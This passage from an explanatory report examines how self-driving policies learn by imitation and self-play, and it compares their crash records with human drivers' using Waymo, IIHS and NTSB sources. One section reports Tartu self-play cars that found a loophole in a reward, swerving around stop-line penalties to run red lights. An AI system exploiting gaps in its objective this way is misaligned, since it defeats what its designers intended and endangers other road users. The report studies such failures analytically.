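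The rewards covered reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and in the lane, driving smoothly, and not running red lights or stop signs. The researchers gave each road user its own random mixture of these rewards and hid the mixture from the others. Some drivers were cautious, others tended to run lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The researchers included these erratic drivers so that the policy would stay safe without other people's cooperation. GIGAFLOW is therefore the first method here to address the false expectation that others will yield.

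The policy then beat the best specialised planners on three benchmarks without training on any of them. In 44,097 scenarios built from real driving, it had 187 collisions, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because simulated drivers swerved into it or because the scenario began with vehicles overlapping.

They also report more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. This is weak evidence about safety on real roads, because every other vehicle in the simulation ran the same policy with its settings adjusted toward safety, and there were no tired human drivers.

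Self-play relies on rewards for everything, so a badly chosen one does more damage. For example, because later rewards count for less, a long enough wait at a red light reduces the value of reaching the destination by more than the penalty for running the light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the destination earns 1 point, running the light loses 0.5, and a reward shrinks by 1% for each 0.3-second step. A ten-second wait reduces the value of the destination to 0.72, a loss of 0.28, so the policy waits. A one-minute wait reduces it to 0.13, a loss of 0.87, so the policy drives through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by keeping red lights to ten seconds or less in training, and found that the policy still waited at longer ones in the benchmarks.

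*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes several such problems in similar policies, which a University of Tartu team trained on a map of Tartu. The researchers penalised cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars learned to pull into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and go through the red light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because the researchers' definition of a violation differed from the benchmark's.

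Their policy also hit curbs. In 18% of the 56 failures they examined on real-world scenarios, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, it turned away from the edge too sharply and its rear end hit the curb. This policy had not learned by imitating people, so hitting a curb is poor evidence that imitation is to blame.

### Conventions that people don't share

Sisask and colleagues had copies of the Tartu policy drive both cars in 63 encounters. One car came along a main road, and the other approached from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter.

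The cars had found a way to share the junction that didn't depend on the markings, which works as long as everyone follows it. A human on the main road would expect to go first, so a car that pulls out of the side road counting on that driver to brake makes the same mistake as the Google car. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other drivers' cooperation as one of the policy's main faults. Their cars received no penalty for failing to give way at these lines, and their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, so the result doesn't show that larger self-play systems behave the same way.

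Other groups that use self-play started with rewards and found that they needed some imitation, the reverse of Waymo's approach. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that policies trained purely by self-play can learn "effective but alien driving conventions". They add an imitation term based on only 30 minutes of human driving, about 1/2,500 of what comparable imitation methods use, and report that the resulting policies coordinate with recorded human drivers they had not seen in training. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards the self-play policy for behaving as a large model of human driving would.

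Thirty minutes of driving may be enough to teach a policy which side of an obstacle people prefer or who goes first at a junction, but it is unlikely to include a blocked storm drain. Self-play may not help with such cases either, because the simulated worlds are so simple. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which extends the method to policies that drive from camera images, acknowledges that its simulator represents vehicles as boxes and lanes as lines, and so leaves out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. A policy trained only in that simulator can't learn to look out for sandbags.

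It is also unclear how much self-play contributes. Wang trained one version of DriveZero by self-play, with up to ten other vehicles running the same policy, and another in which only one car was learning. The two scored about the same across six closed-loop tests. Rewards and practice may matter more than self-play, though these tests may contain too few close negotiations between vehicles to reveal a difference.

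### Simulated drivers who respond wrongly

A policy trained in simulation learns how simulated drivers behave. If they yield too readily, the policy will learn to pull out in front of them. Suppose that completing a merge in front of a bus earns 1 point, hitting the bus loses 4, and the car always hits a bus that doesn't yield. Merging then gains points on average only if the chance of yielding is above 80%. In a simulator where buses yield 93% of the time, the policy gains an average of 0.65 points per merge and learns to merge. If real buses yield 53% of the time, as in the earlier example, it loses an average of 1.35 points per merge. A simulator built from recorded merges could easily contain this error, because the recordings overstate how often a bus yields.

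The opposite error is also possible. Some simulators use a learned model to drive all the traffic. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one car is outside the model's control, as it would be if a planner were learning to drive it. In one scene, when the model controlled every car, they all continued through a junction. When the researchers instead made the front car follow its recording and stop for a yellow light, the simulated car behind ran into it. A policy trained there would learn that stopping at lights leads to being hit from behind.

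To measure this, Schofield and colleagues made one car in each of 4,393 simulated scenes follow its recording. The simulation became clearly less realistic in 17% of scenes with one model, 36% with a second and 0.6% with a third. The second model had scored higher than the first on the usual measure of realism, so a developer who relied on that measure would have chosen the worse of the two for training a self-driving car. The first model's share fell from 17% to 7% when randomly chosen cars followed their recordings during its training.

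Yadav and colleagues had a related difficulty when they tried to replace replayed traffic with simulated neighbours that could react. To keep the neighbours realistic, they gave each one the final position of its recorded counterpart. The neighbours then followed their recorded paths almost exactly and barely responded to the car. A simulator for merging needs drivers who respond to the car and refuse to let it in about as often as real people do. A recording in which no car tried to merge in front of the drivers contains little evidence of how often they would refuse.

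### Limits that veto a path

Rewards make a policy less likely to choose an unsafe action, while a fixed limit rules the action out. The planner proposes a path, separate software checks it against rules that engineers wrote, and the car takes another path or brakes if the proposed one fails the check. Lu and colleagues mention such a rule-based layer as a possible addition to BC-SAC, but they didn't test one.

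A limit on merging could allow the car to pull out only if an approaching bus is further away than the bus's stopping distance. The car would then calculate whether the bus could stop, rather than predict that it will yield. In the 2016 collision, the stopping distance was 21 metres with gentle braking, slightly more than the bus had, so this rule would have prevented the merge. If the engineers had assumed harder braking, the rule might have allowed it. Repeating the check as the Lexus edged out would have helped more, because at 2 mph the car could have stopped almost at once.

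This rule doesn't account for whether the bus driver has noticed the car or thinks it is stuck. A bus 40 metres away passes the check even if its driver is looking at a passenger. In dense traffic, where a gap opens only after a car has started to move in, the rule can leave the car waiting indefinitely. The check also depends on what the sensors detect, so a path over the sandbags passes if the sensors miss them.

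Fixed limits work best against traffic violations copied from human drivers that are easy to define. The rule "Come to a complete stop before the line" has few exceptions, and a car that obeys it will stop at an empty junction even if its training data contained only rolling stops. A ban on crossing a double yellow line works less well as a fixed limit, because the car would get stuck behind every stopped delivery truck. Canevaro and colleagues point out that a car making way for an emergency vehicle may have to leave its lane or, where the law allows, pass a red light. They are discussing rewards, but the problem is worse for fixed limits, because nothing else can outweigh them.

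A veto also has to leave the car with a safe alternative. Stopping was safe for the Lexus at 2 mph, but a robotaxi that stops halfway around a delivery truck is left standing in the oncoming lane, as Zoox's vehicles were.

Hand-written rules can still account for much of a learned planner's success. Canevaro and colleagues cite a hybrid planner, RITP, whose performance improved by more than 60% when such rules adjusted its paths as a last step.

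### What the companies combine

Waymo's researchers developed BC-SAC and NVIDIA's developed CAT-K, but neither paper shows what runs in cars on the road today. The companies describe their deployed systems in much less detail than their research.

Waymo describes three connected parts in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*: the software that drives, a simulator for training and testing it, and a critic that looks for poor driving. The component that generates the car's path also produces signals for checking it. Waymo doesn't specify there which rewards it uses, how much weight it still gives to human demonstrations, or how the car chooses between two paths when a check fails, all of which would determine how close its cars wait to a curb.

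Tesla has described training its network to imitate good human driving, with special training to obey stop signs, but it is unclear from these descriptions whether a separate rule can override the network at a junction. If no rule can, whether the car stops completely depends on how well the training worked.

NVIDIA is more open about its research models, some of which add reinforcement learning to imitation. For production cars, NVIDIA pairs a learned driving system with a conventional one that runs in parallel as a safety check. NVIDIA's descriptions of the design don't include figures for how often the conventional system steps in, or how often it blocks a manoeuvre that a good driver would have made. Those figures would show how much the car still depends on written rules.

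## Whether human drivers would have avoided these crashes

Researchers can test whether people would have avoided a self-driving car's crash by replaying the conflict in simulation with a model of an attentive driver, or by comparing how often self-driving cars and people crash over many millions of miles. A replay examines a single event, and its result depends on how accurately the model represents a human driver. Crash rates come from real crashes but can't show what a person would have done in any particular one. The two methods also set different standards, because the modelled driver is always alert, while crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

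### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo calls its earlier model of a human driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Its reaction time depends on the situation. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) treats a reaction as a response to surprise. For example, a driver assumes that the car in front will keep moving, sees signs that it is braking, and acts once the signs are strong enough. A reviewer marks when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete. The model then predicts the reaction time from the interval between the two, using a statistical relationship fitted to real crashes and near-crashes.

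Once the modelled driver reacts, it brakes harder and harder for about 0.3 seconds, until it is slowing at 8.3 metres per second squared. It can also swerve.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) compared NIEON with Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In 36 avoidable cases, the software had to respond to someone else's unexpected move. It avoided 20 of these collisions with ordinary precautions, such as slowing early. In the other 16 cases, it had to brake or swerve hard, and it avoided 12 collisions to NIEON's 10. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk in those 16 cases, and NIEON removed 84%. A difference of two collisions is small, but the software also did better in each of the six cases where either it or NIEON crashed, mainly because it reacted sooner.

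NIEON, the modelled human driver, starts at the speed and position the Waymo had when the conflict began, so the comparison can't show whether a person would have been driving more slowly or leaving more room. In one reconstruction, NIEON started at the speed limit because the Waymo was travelling at the limit, and it did slightly worse than the real driver, who had been travelling just below it.

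NIEON also models only how a driver responds to other people's surprising moves. It can't show whether a person would have pulled out at Castro Street in 2016, because the Google car made the surprising move there. For the same reason, it can't show whether a person would have avoided hitting a curb or rolling through a stop sign.

Scanlon and colleagues tested the software in place of the 52 drivers who had made the surprising move in the Chandler crashes, and it avoided every collision. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat those drivers' mistakes. But the test only covered crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal mistakes that only software makes.

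### The model developed with TU Delft

In June 2026, *Nature Communications* published a more complete model by researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) calls it ReD, for "reference driver", and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also models how the person chooses between braking and swerving and keeps revising that choice.

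*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives roughly what a driver sees: how large the other vehicle appears and how fast its apparent size is changing. The model cannot detect changes below a certain threshold, so it is slow to detect that a distant car is braking. It then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow the rules, such as staying in lane or giving way. If the other vehicle breaks a rule, the model favours such paths less.

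At each step, the model measures how badly the driver's current plan is likely to turn out and adds this to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold, the modelled driver looks for a new plan, weighing a possible collision against losing speed, leaving the lane and braking harshly. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes another 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph), 1.5 seconds apart, when the front car braked hard. The modelled driver needed 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so it began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

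Schumann and colleagues tested the model in three kinds of conflict. When a car in front braked, the model's reaction times matched those of human drivers in earlier studies, including the tendency to react later when the gap is longer. The team also used a driving-simulator experiment from *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), in which an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. Most people crashed when the oncoming car headed straight at them, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs.

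The researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit these two conflicts, then left it unchanged for the third, in which a car turned right on red without giving way. In that conflict, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human participants'. This result is the best evidence for the model because the researchers had not fitted it to this data, though each version of the experiment had only 26 participants.

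The third conflict also shows that people crash because they expect others to yield. When Schumann and colleagues removed the modelled driver's assumption that others follow the rules, it reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision, but it was unrealistically timid in ordinary traffic. The test driver in 2016 also expected the bus to yield, which is a mistake that attentive people make.

The published model can't replay that merge properly, because it assumes the other vehicle doesn't respond to the driver. The way it handles apparent size also works only for objects straight ahead. Schumann and colleagues write that the model needs further work to handle pedestrians stepping out from the side and road users hidden behind other vehicles. Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates danger, but the three published tests concern reactions to a vehicle already causing a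 conflict.

The two NIEON papers' authors all worked at Waymo, as did four of the new model's seven authors and the simulator experiment's lead author. Waymo therefore measures its cars against a model of a human driver that it builds itself. That doesn't make the model wrong, and academics can test it because Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use. To check a claim about a particular crash, they would also need the car's recordings.

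### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where it was travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

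According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo adds that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement doesn't name the model or include the calculation.

A collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, which matters a great deal to a child, but the difference comes from a small gap in when the two drivers start braking. If both brake at 8 metres per second squared, the Waymo has to start 3.2 metres before the point of contact to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the modelled human starts 1.2 metres before it to slow to 14 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2 metres between them in about a quarter of a second. A human who reacted 0.2 seconds sooner than the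 model predicts would have hit the girl at about 9 mph instead of 14. The Waymo's reaction still looks better than a person's, but a small error in the estimate of human reaction time would greatly change the size of its advantage.

The car's speed before the girl appeared may have mattered more. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that such models start too late. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he argues that a careful driver would have taken extra care near stopped cars and children at drop-off time, before any child ran out.

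Suppose that the attentive human needs one second to react. At 17 mph, that driver travels 7.6 metres before braking. Waymo's figure of 14 mph then implies that the girl became visible about 8.8 metres before the point of contact:

7.6 + 1.2 = 8.8 metres

At 12 mph, the same driver would travel 5.4 metres while reacting and 1.8 metres while braking:

5.4 + 1.8 = 7.2 metres

The driver would have stopped 1.6 metres short of the girl without reacting any faster. The Waymo would also have stopped in time from 12 mph. It might have missed her without stopping, because she was crossing from the car's left and was almost past it when its front right hit her.

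It is harder to establish whether people would have driven at 12 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, although a 15 mph school zone had ended only 40 feet earlier. Many drivers might have gone faster than the Waymo, and none of these accounts gives the speed of human drivers on that street. Koopman's careful driver is a standard for how people ought to drive, so the objection doesn't show that a typical parent would have avoided the girl. But Waymo's comparison still leaves out one of the main ways good drivers avoid crashes. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

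NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), examines whether the car used appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it released its account in March. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

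### Crash rates over millions of miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that self-driving companies had to file with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Companies report far more minor crashes than people do, so a direct comparison would be unfair to the companies. The researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

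That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles of driverless operation by Waymo, the only company that had released its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 crashes. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction is roughly 60 to 76%. Even if the researchers had wrongly excluded half of the relevant crashes, Waymo's rate would have been about a third lower than the human one.

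The results differed widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample there was too small to support a firm conclusion. Dense traffic may explain the smaller advantage in San Francisco, although some of the difference could be due to chance. The study ends before 2025, when Waymo described making its cars more assertive, so it can't show how that change affected crashes.

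Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports the company's own, more recent analysis, which covers 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, 93% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The figure for injury crashes is close to IIHS's 81%. This is reassuring because IIHS did its own analysis, but both analyses rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

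These rates are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on the roads where they operate. They are weaker evidence that the cars drive better than an alert person, because some of their advantage comes from never being drunk, sleepy or on the phone.

### Seventy-eight serious crashes

Self-driving cars can have a low overall crash rate and still have crashes that a person would have avoided, and finding those crashes means reading the individual reports. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 24, someone hit the Waymo from a different direction. In two, nobody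 hit the Waymo. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four, which included the Santa Monica collision.

Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars from behind. Waymos ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Rear-end impacts make up a large share of Waymo's crashes partly because the cars have so few crashes of other kinds, so that share doesn't necessarily mean that Waymos brake in ways that surprise other drivers. A few may have done so, including one that stopped for an emergency vehicle that possibly didn't exist.

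Understanding AI judged that Waymo's own mistakes were mostly excessive caution because all of them, apart from the one in Santa Monica, involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In one case, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that it wasn't qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it in just over two minutes. Then an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In another case, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

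Calling these decisions cautious is generous. A car stopped just past a freeway entrance endangers everyone who joins behind it, even though stopping is usually the safe choice when a car can't continue as planned. Most people who found themselves on the wrong freeway would have driven to the next exit. This crash is a better example of an error people would avoid than most others in the review, although the Waymo itself hit nothing.

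The review is also limited because it relies on descriptions that Waymo wrote and leaves out minor collisions, such as a wheel scraping a curb.

### Fewer crashes, but different ones

A fleet can crash much less than people and still have one kind of crash far more often. In this invented example, each group drives 100 million miles:

| Crashes | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
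| After stopping in a moving lane without good reason | 1 | 10 |
| All others | 399 | 118 |
| Total | 400 | 128 |

The fleet has 68% fewer crashes than human drivers would, the same reduction that IIHS found, but ten times as many of the unusual kind. At the human rate, there would have been one of these crashes instead of ten. Critics are therefore right that people would have avoided about nine of them, even though the fleet is much safer overall.

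The total number of crashes is a poor guide to whether engineers have fixed such a fault. If they eliminated all ten crashes, the total would fall from 128 to 118, which could happen by chance. They would have to count crashes of that kind separately, and even then they would need many miles of driving to see a difference.

Human drivers may be better than Waymo's cars at stopping for school buses, though this dispute is about traffic violations rather than crashes. Koopman estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at stopping for buses that were picking up or dropping off children. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses and notes that none of the incidents caused a collision.

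None of these records isolates the effect of imitation, because they concern whole systems. If a Waymo rarely runs into the car in front, the reason could be lidar, constant attention, a hand-written rule or good demonstrations. The freeway crash began with a routing error, and nothing suggests that the car had copied a person who stopped there. We therefore can't judge how well imitation works from low crash rates or from an odd crash. To measure its effect, a company would have to compare two versions of the same car that differed only in how they learned to drive, as Lu and colleagues did in simulation. On public roads, each version might need to drive tens of millions of miles, because Waymo's cars had only about one crash that people would report to the police per 800,000 miles.
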